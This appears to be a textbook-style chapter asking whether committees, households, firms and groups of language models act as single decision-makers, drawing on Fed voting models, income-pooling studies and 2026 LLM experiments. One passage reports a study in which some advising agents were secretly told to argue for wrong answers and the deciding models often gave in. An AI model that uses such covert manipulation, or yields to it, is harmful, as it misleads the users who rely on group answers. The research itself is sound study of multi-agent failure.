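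Even if there were a cycle, the records would seldom show it. Detecting a cycle among three options takes three comparisons, but under the usual amendment procedure a legislature makes only two. It drops the option that loses the first vote and never compares it with the option left out of that vote, as happened with the original school bill.

### Proposals that never reach a vote

The records also lack votes on some subjects altogether. In the earlier example of an agenda setter, a majority would prefer 3 to the fallback of 3.5, but the setter wants 4 and has no reason to propose anything that could pass, so 3.5 stays in place. Because no vote is recorded, an observer might conclude that nobody wanted a change.

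In 2013 the US Senate passed a major immigration bill by 68 votes to 32. Many observers thought it could also have passed the House with the votes of most Democrats and a minority of Republicans, but the House's Republican leaders never put it to a vote. The House's recorded votes therefore omit one of its most important decisions that year.

In the Council of Ministers, governments may settle their differences before the meeting and then all vote for a law that several of them disliked. Preferences estimated from those votes would show far more agreement than the experts described, as with the unanimous vote for plan K in the committee of three. Expert interviews avoid this error, but the European data still leave out proposals that the Commission withdrew or that governments had not settled by the end of the study. If governments compromise only when it is fairly easy to do so, a sample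 of completed laws will make them look more cooperative than they are.

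## What central banks, firms and households show

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, looks more like a single decision-maker than Congress does. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which has twelve voting members, sets the country's main interest rate. Transcripts of its meetings show that the committee always adopts the policy its chair proposes, although at least one member dissents at about a third of meetings. The simplest explanation is that the chair decides and the others go along, but the chair may instead propose only what a majority will accept.

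Both explanations predict the same votes, so counting votes cannot show which is right. A better test changes something that should matter only if there are several members, such as who makes the proposal, who receives the money or what happens if they fail to agree. A unified agent will choose as before if the options and the information stay the same.

### The chair of the Federal Reserve

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia built a model in which the chair has to win over the median member. Members agree on the best inflation rate, but some worry more about overshooting it and others about undershooting it, so some always want a higher interest rate than others. A change needs a majority and the chair's consent. The chair proposes first. If the committee refuses, the median member makes the next proposal with probability γ and the chair does so with probability 1 − γ, and so on until a proposal passes.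 Each round carries a very small risk that the talks end and the rate stays where it was. A lower γ makes the chair stronger, and a γ of zero gives Romer and Rosenthal's model.

Suppose the median member wants a rate of 3 per cent and the chair wants 4. The median minds a rate that is too high as much as one that is too low, while the chair minds a low rate a little more than twice as much as a high one. The model then gives these new rates:

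| γ | Current rate 2% | Current rate 3.5% | Current rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 3.5% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 3% | 3.5% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| Chair decides alone | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia call a committee with a γ of 0.6 moderately inclusive. Whichever of the chair and the median member wants the smaller change decides how far the rate moves, because the other has more to lose if the talks fail. The median member therefore sets the size of a rise and the chair sets the size of a cut. When the current rate is between 3 and 4 per cent, they cannot agree on any change. The median member never makes a counter-proposal in this model, because the chair anticipates it and the first proposal passes.

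They fitted the model to 274 scheduled meetings between October 1974 and December 2008, leaving out the three years from October 1979 when the Fed targeted bank reserves instead of an interest rate. For each meeting they used the rate already in force and the economic figures members had at the time. In the alternative "dictator" model, the chair sets the rate alone but leaves it unchanged if it is within a quarter of a percentage point of the chair's preferred rate.

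The committee left the rate unchanged at 53 per cent of these meetings. The moderately inclusive model predicts 56 per cent and the dictator model 7 per cent. The dictator model also predicts that the rate would move in opposite directions at consecutive meetings 59 per cent of the time. The committee model predicts 13 per cent, and the actual figure was 3 per cent. The table gives the results for each chair, using unemployment as the measure of the economy, with errors in percentage points.

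| Chair | Rate unchanged: actual | Committee model | Dictator model | Average error: committee | Average error: dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns | 42% | 38% | 23% | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Miller | 20% | 45% | 13% | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Volcker | 55% | 55% | 11% | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Greenspan | 60% | 60% | 9% | 0.41 | 1.13 |
| Bernanke | 48% | 47% | 20% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The moderately inclusive version also fitted better under every chair than versions with a more extreme γ. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia conclude that no chair, however able or forceful, could move far from the median view. They write that the committee model also does better under every chair on the Akaike criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. But their own figures show that the dictator model scores better for Burns when unemployment is the measure (95.5 against 102.0, where lower is better). The two models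 score almost the same for Miller, who chaired only 15 of the meetings.

A bigger weakness is that the dictator in this contest is a poor specimen. Imagine one official whose ideal rate is r, who starts from a rate q, and who dislikes changing it. This official picks the rate i that minimises

(i − r)² + k|i − q|

where k measures the dislike of change. If r is 3.5 and k is 1, the official leaves any rate between 3 and 4 alone, raises a lower rate to 3 and cuts a higher one to 4. That is exactly what the committee with γ = 0.6 does. The estimates give some reason to suspect that reluctance of this kind is part of the story. Under Greenspan they put the favourite rates of the chair and the median 4.3 percentage points apart, which is hard to believe of colleagues who usually disagree about a quarter or half a point.

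The rate decisions therefore rule out a chair who adjusts rates freely, but not a cautious one. To tell a cautious chair from a committee, a researcher would have to observe a change in the median member while the chair stays the same. The range of rates that nobody can change would then shift only in the committee model.

Transcripts give limited evidence of what individual members want. In September 1977, Burns's committee took several straw polls before it found a proposal that passed, by seven votes to five. Henry Chappell and colleagues inferred members' preferred rates from the records and estimated that Burns's opinion had a weight of 40 to 50 per cent in the committee's decisions, which is a lot for one member of twelve but well short of full control. Members' stated preferences are imperfect evidence, though, because members may already be allowing for what the others would accept.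 Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less inclined to dissent after 1993, when they learned that the Fed would publish their deliberations after a five-year delay.

### Five central banks and one pattern

Central banks have quite different formal rules. At the Bank of England each member has one vote and the governor can lose the vote, as Mervyn King did in August 2005. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010), in *Monetary Policy by Committee*, compared four ways of deciding: a dictator, a chair who controls the agenda, a simple majority that follows the median member, and a consensus rule that requires more than a bare majority for any change. They estimated each model on the decisions of the Bank of England, the Bank of Canada, the European Central Bank, the Swedish Riksbank and the Federal Reserve. The consensus model fitted best for all five.

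Researchers infer that central bankers share unwritten rules that matter more than the written ones, much as the European Union's governments seldom use their power to outvote one another. A consensus rule has the same effect as a moderately inclusive chair, since in both cases the interest rate moves only as far as a reluctant member allows. *The Role of the Chairman* suggests that the chair wants to avoid losing a vote because a loss could damage the credibility of the chair and the committee, so it has the chair propose only what can win a clear majority. But the comparison again omits an official who decides alone and dislikes change.

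Committees can be slow even when their members agree. In Riboni and Ruge-Murcia's *The Dynamic (In)efficiency of Monetary Policy by Committee* (2005), this happens because today's interest rate is the fallback at the next meeting. Suppose there are only two meetings, and at each the chair makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to one other member. Both give the second meeting half as much weight as the first. They agree that 3 per cent is best today, but there is an even chance that at the next meeting the chair will want 4 and the other member 2. If so, neither will let the rate move towards the other's ideal.

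| Rate before the first meeting | Rate both think best | Rate they adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 3.2% |
| 2.7% | 3% | 2.9% |
| 3.1% | 3% | 3.1% |
| 3.5% | 3% | 3.2% |

Both committee members would do better with a rate of 3 per cent now and 3.2 per cent next time. But the chair will not cut from 3.5 per cent all the way to 3, because if the two later disagreed, the other member would have no reason to let the rate rise again. A single official could set 3 per cent now and a different rate next time.

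The even chance of disagreement in this example roughly matches the Bank of England's voting record from June 1997 to January 2005, if a unanimous vote counts as agreement. After a divided vote, the next vote was also divided about 80 per cent of the time. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia warn that votes are an imperfect guide to the model's two states. Still, the mechanism implies that members will resist even a change they all want if they expect to disagree soon, which caution alone would not imply.

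### The Federal Reserve's votes in 2026

The Fed's five meetings from April to October 2026 show how much disagreement can lie behind a chair's unbroken record.

| Meeting | Decision | Vote | What the dissenters wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Stay at 3.5–3.75% | 8–4 | One a cut, three a change of wording |
| 17 June | Stay | 12–0 | – |
| 29 July | Stay | 9–3 | A rise of a quarter point |
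| 16 September | Rise to 3.75–4% | Unanimous | – |
| 28 October | Stay | 10–2 | A rise of a quarter point |

The four dissents on the Federal Open Market Committee in April were the most since October 1992, according to Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026). Three of the four dissenters agreed with the majority about the interest rate, so it would be a mistake to count all four as votes against it. One of the three, Lorie Logan, objected in *Statement from Dallas Fed President Lorie Logan on FOMC dissent* that the committee's published statement implied the next change would most likely be a cut. A model in which members choose only an interest rate would miss this dispute.

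The Federal Reserve (2026) recorded no dissent in June and three votes for a rise in July, and seven weeks later the whole committee voted for one. Mueller (2026), in *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*, pointed to the gap between the committee's chair, Kevin Warsh, and President Trump. Trump had long demanded lower rates, as Irwin (2026) notes in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*. The vote does not show whether Warsh led his colleagues to the rise or followed them. He could have proposed it in September, once most members were ready, whether he had wanted it since July or had never wanted it.

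The committee then left the rate unchanged in October, with inflation at 3.7 per cent. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) quotes an economist who found this hard to reconcile with the committee's repeated pledge to restore price stability. The decision is puzzling if one agent made both it and the pledge, but less so if ten members thought waiting was compatible with the pledge and two did not. A single cautious official might also have waited, however.

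Warsh has also used a power that does not appear in voting records. In October he announced that some meetings would cover strategy and make no policy decisions, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). The committee cannot change policy at those meetings, so the fallback stays in force for longer.

### Whose income is it?

Economists can test the single-agent model more sharply for households than for central banks because they can observe which partner receives the money. If a couple acts as a single agent, its spending depends on its total income and not on which partner received it, a property called income pooling.

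Suppose a couple has £500 a week. If the wife decided alone, she would spend 30 per cent of it on the children; the husband would spend 10 per cent. Suppose also that each partner's influence is proportional to the income he or she receives. If the wife receives £100 and the husband £400, they spend 14 per cent, or £70, on the children. If £50 of his income went to her instead, they would spend £80, whereas a unified agent would still spend £70 because the couple's total income is unchanged.

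The test needs a change in who receives the money that leaves everything else unchanged. Simply comparing couples in which the wife earns more with couples in which she earns less is not enough, because a wife who works longer hours may buy more work clothes and childcare whoever makes the decisions.

In the late 1970s, the British government abolished a tax allowance for children, which had mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, and expanded a cash benefit paid to mothers. By 1980 the benefit was worth about £500 a year to a mother of two, or roughly 8 per cent of average male earnings. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales reported in 1997 that families with children then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. Their finding became the best-known evidence against income pooling.

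In 2005 Julie Hotchkiss examined childless couples, whom the reform did not affect. Their spending on women's clothing rose similarly relative to men's, so something else, such as fashion or changes in women's work, probably explains that part of the original result. Childless couples can't be used to check the result for children's clothing. Jennifer Ward-Batts later studied the reform using records of individual households instead of the original study's group averages, and again rejected the hypothesis that couples pool their income.

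The result also bears on what partners fall back on when they can't agree. If the fallback were divorce, the reform should have made little difference, since a divorced mother who kept the children would have received the benefit either way. Lundberg and Pollak had proposed in 1993 that the fallback is usually an uncooperative marriage, in which each partner spends his or her own money. The reform changed that fallback by moving the benefit from the father's pay to the mother.

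One objection to the British evidence is that a single decision-maker might also spend "child benefit" on children because of its name. Randomised programmes avoid this problem by paying the same benefit, under the same name, to mothers in some places and fathers in others. Their results are mixed. In North Macedonia, Alex Armand and colleagues found that paying mothers raised the share of spending on food by 4 to 5 percentage points. Experiments in Morocco and Kenya found little difference between paying wives and paying husbands.

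If a couple's spending depends on which partner receives the money, that is stronger evidence against a single set of household preferences than unchanged spending is for one. Spending may stay the same because the wife hands the money over, because both partners want the same things, or because their influence depends on something that a small payment doesn't change. Ingvild Almås and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test in North Macedonia, offering women a choice between a payment to themselves and a larger one to their husbands. In a household with a single set of preferences, the woman would choose the larger payment, but many women accepted less money for the household in order to receive it themselves.

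Economists can also use price changes to test the single-agent model, even without knowing what each member of a household earned. Under this model, if a consumer is compensated for price rises, a small increase in the price of bread changes wine purchases exactly as much as the same increase in the price of wine changes bread purchases. Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori found in 1998 that single people in Canada passed this test and couples failed it. The couples' purchases fit a model in which two people always reach a Pareto-optimal agreement but their relative influence varies with prices and incomes.

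Some households use their resources inefficiently. Christopher Udry studied farming families in Burkina Faso in which husbands and wives worked separate plots. The wives' plots produced much less than their husbands' plots planted with the same crop in the same year, largely because they received less labour and fertiliser. He estimated in 1996 that families lost about 6 per cent of their output by dividing these resources unevenly. A single decision-maker would have moved fertiliser to the wives' plots, and so would a couple who could rely on a promise to share the extra harvest.

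### The firm as a coalition

In 1962 James March described the business firm as a political coalition and its executives as brokers. He was disputing the idea that firms have less trouble of this kind because an owner or a chief executive can give orders. Managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers each demand something in return for taking part, and the firm's goals are the terms they settle on.

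March and Richard Cyert developed this idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). The parties make side payments to one another, partly in money and partly in promises about policy, such as a research budget or a say in appointments. These bargains usually produce a list of minimum standards for production, stocks, sales, market share and profit, rather than a function that anyone could maximise. The standards may conflict. For example, the sales department wants large stocks so that no customer has to wait, while the finance department wants small ones. Cyert and March argued that firms often cope by attending to one goal at a time, building up stocks after customers complain and running them down after a bad set of accounts.

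This works as long as the firm has what Cyert and March called organisational slack, which means it pays its members more than the minimum needed to keep them. In good years the slack grows and hides the conflict. In bad years the firm finds savings that a profit-maximiser would have made already. If a firm suddenly cuts costs when its profits fall, without any change in prices or technology, that is evidence that it is a coalition. The evidence is not conclusive, because finding savings takes managers' time, and even a single owner might not look for them until they were needed.

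Cyert and March also tried to predict a department store's prices from the rules its buyers used. For ordinary goods, the rule was to divide the cost by 0.6 and round to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $6 sold for $9.95. The rules gave the exact price about 95 per cent of the time. This shows only that the department followed a routine, which might still have been close to the most profitable one.

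In 1988, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts approached the conflict from the opposite direction, assuming that everyone in the firm is rational. They asked what happens when a manager can make decisions that matter a great deal to employees. The manager must listen to employees because they have information the manager needs, and they will spend working time on lobbying, flattery and selective reports. Milgrom and Roberts called the resulting losses influence costs.

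Suppose two employees want the same promotion, which comes with a $20,000 raise. Picking the better one is worth $4,000 to the firm, and each candidate spends working time worth a quarter of the raise, or $5,000, making their case.

| Policy | Gain from a better choice | Time lost to lobbying | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen, pay rise of $20,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | −6,000 |
| Promote by seniority | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
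| Listen, pay rise of $2,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The first row applies if listening always reveals the better candidate, and the second if seniority picks that candidate half the time. The firm does better to ignore the evidence, or to make pay in the two jobs so similar that the candidates have little reason to fight over the decision. Milgrom and Roberts used this reasoning to explain why airlines let flight attendants choose routes by seniority, since the choice matters a lot to the attendants and very little to the airline.

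Rules of this sort are hard to explain if the firm is one agent. Free information can never lower a unified agent's expected utility, because the agent can always ignore it. An organisation that forbids its managers to hear arguments is acting as if hearing them does harm, and it does when the people making the arguments have their own interests.

Company accounts allow a test much like the one for couples. If a firm pools its divisions' money, each division's investment should depend on its own prospects and on the money available to the whole firm, whichever division earned it. Hyun-Han Shin and René Stulz found in 1998 that investment depended much more on a division's own cash flow than on that of the other divisions. But a division with plenty of cash may also have better prospects. As a check, similar to the use of childless couples in the British study, Judith Chevalier looked at companies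 that later merged. She found similar investment patterns before the mergers, when neither company could have been subsidising the other.

The fall in oil prices in 1986 gave a cleaner comparison because it cut oil companies' cash without making their other businesses less promising. Owen Lamont found that the companies reduced investment in those other businesses too, so the divisions shared funds to some extent. This fits a unified firm that finds it costly to borrow, but also a coalition in which every division has to take part of the cut.

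### When a group faces an outsider

Unions, trading blocs and boards often have to agree among themselves before they can bargain with anyone else. Anesi and Buisseret (2023) show in *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* that this requirement can make every member want a tougher line than they would take alone.

Their example has five members and an outsider who bears a cost from any agreement. The members do not know this cost. Suppose there are two rounds, and the group makes one offer in each. The cost is equally likely to be 2 or 4 and is the same in both rounds. Each member's benefit from a deal is a new random number between 4 and 8 in each round, and everyone can see it. The second round counts half as much as the first.

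In the second round, an offer of 4 is sure to succeed, while an offer of 2 succeeds half the time. A member with a benefit of b gets b − 4 from offering 4 and an average of (b − 2)/2 from offering 2, so members with benefits above 6 want to offer 4 and the rest want to risk offering 2. If the group already knows the cost, the members agree on offering exactly that amount.

In the first round, the gamble has to be an offer of 3. If the group offered less, a low-cost outsider would do better to refuse, pass for a high-cost one and collect 4 in the second round. The group learns the outsider's cost from the response to an offer of 3, but learns nothing from the response to a safe offer of 4. The table shows which members prefer to gamble.

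| Who controls the second-round offer | Members who gamble in the first round |
|---|---|
| The member alone | Those with benefits below 5.75 |
| A majority of the five | Those with benefits below 5.91 |
| Somebody else | Those with benefits below 6 |

Members who expect to have less control later place more value on information that will settle the disagreement. A member with a benefit of 5.8 would choose the safe option alone but takes the risk as part of a majority-rule group. Psychologists have long observed in experiments that groups bargain harder than individuals, and have usually attributed this to group psychology. Anesi and Buisseret show that rational members would do so too, though the difference in this example is small.

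The tougher line also makes a breakdown more likely, and members who badly want a deal may give up power to avoid a breakdown. Suppose the five members' benefits in the first round are 7.5, 7, 5.8, 5 and 4.5. Under majority rule, the last three vote for the gamble. The first two can offer the member with 5.8 sole control of both rounds. She then prefers the safe offer, and all three are better off than under majority rule. Since these three are a majority, they can change the rule.

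In an earlier version with unlimited rounds, Anesi and Buisseret (2022) proved in *The Politics of Collective Principals* that such trades continue until one member decides everything. That member may be a dictator by rule, or may control the agenda so well that the vote makes no difference. An outsider who met the group late enough could treat it as one decision-maker, but could not have predicted from the members' original preferences which member would decide.

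The proof assumes that members care mostly about the near future and that the group can change its rules by the same vote it uses to decide on offers. Many groups cannot change their rules that way. European Union governments can pass most laws by a qualified majority, but they must agree unanimously to change the treaties that set their voting rules.

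## What committees of language models do

Researchers can run experiments on groups of language models that they can't run on groups of people. They can't rerun a Federal Reserve meeting under a different voting rule, for example, or copy a couple and pay the husband in one copy and the wife in the other. With language models, they can write each member's goal into its instructions, start two copies of the same member from the same point, and keep every message and vote.

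In some of these experiments the members have conflicting goals, as A, B and C do in the committee of three. Vetoes and proposal rights matter most in these cases. In other experiments the members share the goal of answering a factual question correctly and disagree only about the answer. The main danger then is that they make the same mistake or copy one another's mistakes.

### One offer and three votes

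Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one model play three representatives, each with instructions to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative could request a plan, another made a single final offer, and all three voted on it. If any of them voted no, every group got its fallback. One game had these options:

| Plan | Proposer | Requester | Third member | Total |
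|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |

The requester asked for the first plan and the proposer offered the second. The requester would have lost 9 points, so it voted no, and everyone got the fallback.

Like W in the committee of three, the offered plan has the largest total payoff but hurts one member. A unified agent that added up the payoffs would choose it, and the same votes would have passed it under majority rule. The requested plan is the Nash bargaining solution among these four plans, with a product of gains of 10 × 16 × 18 = 2,880. Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter would offer the other compromise, which leaves the other two members better off than the fallback and gives the proposer 57, rather than the 41 it got by holding out for 77.

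A record of the votes alone would make the requester look like the obstacle, though it had asked for a plan that benefited everybody.

Ali had earlier compared majority rule with unanimity using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. In 12 games the members' interests conflicted, and only one of the eight plans benefited all three groups. Ali ran the end of each game twice under each rule, once showing members only which plans the others had nominated and once also showing the others' messages. Of the 24 final offers made under each rule, 15 passed under majority rule, each at one group's expense, and two passed under unanimity, both benefiting all three groups.

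Unanimity therefore protected the groups mainly by leaving them with the fallback. Under unanimity, members proposed the compromise in none of the 24 counteroffers and only two of the final offers. In six other games, one plan was best for everyone, and the members passed it every time under both rules.

The final experiment used 60 new games and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B model. Each game had four plans structured like those in the table. Two copies of the proposer received the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also received the number of groups that would gain from each plan. The committee reached a mutually beneficial agreement in 31 games with these counts and in 6 without them. In 26 games only the copy with the counts succeeded, and in one game only the other copy did.

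The voters behaved predictably. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the requester vetoed all 83 that would have reduced its group's points. The failures came from the proposers. A proposer that reasoned well would not have needed the counts, since it could have worked out the same numbers from the payoffs.

Even the improved result is modest, because two of the four plans benefited everyone and a proposer that picked at random would have offered a mutual gain half the time. Putting the requester's plan to a vote would have offered one in all 60 games. Proposers with the counts chose the requested plan 17 times and the compromise that favoured themselves 14 times. A proposer that picks any plan marked "three" would be expected to split its choices evenly, and Ali notes that the experiment cannot distinguish this shortcut from a real calculation of the votes. The offer that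 Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts appeared in only 14 of the 60 games with the counts, and in two without them.

Ali's proposers usually asked for more than the voters would accept, whereas human proposers in the laboratory usually ask for less than theory predicts, perhaps because they fear a refusal. This may be a weakness of the two models tested, neither of which is among the strongest of late 2026. Only Qwen's proposers faced binding votes both with and without the counts. Members that could negotiate over several rounds might also have found the compromises. The experiments show that copies of one model can block one another when their instructions conflict, so a group of such copies is not necessarily a unified agent.

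### Do models vote strategically?

Ali's voters chose between only two options, so they had nothing to gain from dishonesty. A test of strategic voting needs at least three.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, made up of 600 small elections with five voters, three to five options and five different voting rules. The model sees the other four ballots and its own assigned ranking of the options. A program then tries every ballot the model could cast, up to 120, to check whether any would elect an option the model ranks higher than the one that wins if it votes honestly. In half of the elections, at least one does.

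| Voter | Finds a better result when there is one | Misstates its ranking when that cannot help |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0% | 0% |
| Random ballot | 22% | 93% |
| Perfect strategist | 100% | 0% |

The second column matters because a model that votes erratically will sometimes improve the result by luck. The paper gives these baselines but no results for language models.

The best evidence on measured behaviour comes from *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026). It gave 100 simulated voters personas and economic circumstances and had them choose among seven candidates. The voters then saw the totals and voted again. *PoliticalSim* measured how concentrated the votes were using the effective number of candidates, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. For example, if three candidates get 50, 25 and 25 per cent, the effective number is 2.67.

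When there is only one seat, theory predicts that strategic voters will abandon candidates who cannot win, which leaves about two serious contenders. Under proportional representation, where parties win seats in proportion to their votes, voters have less reason to switch. The table shows the effective number of contenders before and after the poll, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | One seat | Proportional representation |
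|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.89 → 2.45 | 2.99 → 2.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.61 → 1.48 | 4.84 → 2.44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.22 → 2.27 | 4.40 → 2.20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2.59 → 1.80 | 2.95 → 2.15 |

The fall in the one-seat results looks like strategic voting, but voters who simply follow the crowd would also produce a fall. Onami and colleagues therefore checked which candidates voters switched to. With one seat, nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma voters who switched moved from a hopeless candidate to the one they liked best among those with a chance, as a strategic voter would. Llama's voters tended to switch to whoever was popular, regardless of the number of seats. Llama's figure of 1.48 is equivalent to an 80–20 split between two candidates, which strategy does not explain because the runner-up's supporters have no reason to switch.

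The fall under proportional representation also suggests that some voters followed the crowd, but it doesn't prove this, because the election filled only five seats and a small party could still win none. The instructions for the one-seat election told voters that a vote for a hopeless candidate might be wasted and that they could vote strategically. Removing this advice had little effect on the results.

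Models may also be honest when they could gain by lying. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) examines procedures that assign people to jobs or school places from the rankings they report. Under deferred acceptance, applicants apply to their favourite first and move down their list as they are rejected, and none can gain by lying. A modified version produces better matches for applicants but sometimes rewards lying. Models reported their true preferences substantially more often than human volunteers under both procedures. A third procedure, top trading cycles, never rewards lying, but it did not always produce more honesty than the modified version, so the models' honesty did not closely follow their incentives.

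A model's vote can also depend on things that should be irrelevant, such as the order of the options. *LLM Voting*, by Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, found this effect in GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, two models from 2023. An analyst who predicts a committee's decisions from the preferences assigned to its models should therefore test how those models actually vote, rather than assume that they all vote honestly or that they strategize perfectly.

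Onami and colleagues also simulated legislatures that voted on 100 bills. Removing the committee stage changed the outcome for 18 per cent of bills on average, and removing party discipline changed it for 29 per cent. Some outcomes would probably change if the researchers reran the simulation with the same rules, so these figures, especially the first, may overstate the effect of procedure. Debate had little influence on legislators who had already taken a side. Between 1.5 and 5.2 per cent of them, depending on the model, later voted differently.

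### Pooling answers to a factual question

Members who are trying to find a correct answer should be more willing to change their minds, since a colleague's disagreement is evidence that they are wrong. Their problem also differs from the one Arrow studied, which was how to combine preferences. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) treats each agent's answer as its preference and infers from Arrow's theorem that the group has no optimal way to decide. That does not follow when one answer is correct, because the group can judge a procedure by how often it produces that answer. By that standard, Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority voting on yes-or-no questions when competent members judge independently.

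The best procedure may depend on the kind of question. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) reports experiments in which agents running on Meta's Llama 3 models did better on tests of knowledge when they had to reach a consensus, and better on tests of logic when they voted or let one agent act as judge.

The jury theorem's assumption of independence fails if members give in to one another. In Solomon Asch's experiments of 1951, people went along with a unanimous wrong answer on about 32 per cent of trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses that figure as a baseline for a similar test in which a model sees seven other participants give the same wrong answer. Rates differ widely between models. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the proportion of agents that gave in to the majority was 8 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B, 25 per cent for a Gemma model, 39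 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B and 90 per cent for a Llama model. The paper also found that agents that gave in still represented their original premise internally, though much more faintly in Llama. An agent's vote may therefore leave out information the agent holds, as with the jurors who vote against their own evidence.

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested an agent that consults five others and then decides alone. The researchers secretly told some of the five to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such opponents, but their accuracy fell sharply against three. With all five against it, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10 per cent of the time. Longer arguments for the wrong answer and more capable opponents also lowered accuracy. Most of the models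 dated from 2024 and early 2025, but a reasoning model was similarly vulnerable.

Giving in can be reasonable. If the deciding agent and its two honest advisers all have the right answer, three opponents who agree on a wrong one produce a tie, and a fourth puts the wrong answer ahead. An agent that trusted everyone equally would therefore change its answer at about the point where these models did. Their error was to treat the opponents as honest, independent sources.

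Making agents more stubborn also makes them less likely to accept valid corrections. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are unanimously wrong, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when they are unanimously right. With the available remedies for conformity, improving one rate worsens the other.

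### Agreement on the wrong answer

Because models give in so readily, unanimity among them may be less informative than unanimity among people. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared groups of models with groups of people, using records of 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Players must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, but most people get it wrong.

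Shao created one agent for each human participant, gave it the answer that person had chosen before the discussion, and had the agents hold their own discussion. About a fifth of the people had never posted a message, which made human agreement look rarer than it was, so the fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everyone posted. In these groups, 51 per cent of the human discussions ended in full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the agent discussions when the model answered in its ordinary chat mode and 96 per cent when it reasoned at length first. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a second method of matching the groups gave almost the same gaps.

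The agents' agreement was a poor sign that they were right. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle but kept the logic the same. The table shows the percentage of groups in which all members agreed.

| Groups | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, original puzzle | 11% | 13% |
| Reasoning agents, original puzzle | 84% | 12% |
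| Reasoning agents, reworded puzzle | 25% | 74% |

The human figures here include the groups with silent members.

The agents' influence on one another explains only some of this. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, agreement on the original puzzle fell from 87 to 31 per cent in chat mode, but only from 100 to 91 per cent in reasoning mode. The reasoning agents were copies of one model and mostly reached the same answer separately, and they probably made the same mistake separately on the reworded puzzle. As in Dietrich and List's analysis of shared evidence, adding members would not help. A user who gets the same answer from ten copies of a model may have little more evidence than one copy would provide.

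The study covers one puzzle and mainly one model. Groups of another model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed more often than people did, and 42 per cent of these Qwen groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Groups with a shared goal can also fail because their members are too similar. In Riedl (2025), *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, agents that cannot communicate each choose a number, and the total must match a hidden target. They learn only whether the total is too high or too low. Suppose the target is 60 and ten agents each choose 8, for a total of 80. If they all lower their number by 4, the total is 40. If they then all raise it by 4, they are back at 80. The total would reach 60 if five of them changed their number and the other five kept theirs.

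In Riedl's trials with GPT-4.1, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent. Agents given different personas behaved in consistently different ways. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, they began to complement one another and act more like one goal-directed unit. The members had the same goal throughout, so how well the single-agent model fit the group depended partly on their instructions.

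### Is one model a unified agent?

The discussion so far has treated each member of these groups as a single agent with its own goal. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether even one model's choices fit that description.

The researchers asked seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to choose between pairs of items in four tasks. Two tasks had correct answers: which city has more people, and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. In the other two, the models had to choose the funnier joke and which person to sacrifice in a dilemma about a runaway car. Each task had 50 items. The researchers presented every pair many times, in both orders and with four wordings.

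The models' choices contained cycles. In the car dilemmas, for example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Researchers usually attribute such cycles to noise. They assume that the model scores each item with some random error and picks the one with the higher score.

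If that explanation is right, the models' choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses X over Y 70 per cent of the time and Y over Z 60 per cent of the time. The gap between X and Z must be larger than either of the other two, so noise should reverse that choice less often, and the model should choose X over Z at least 70 per cent of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models fell short of this and compared the shortfall with simulated data from a single noisy ordering. In nearly all cases, the models' violations were too large to come from such an ordering. They remained significant when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

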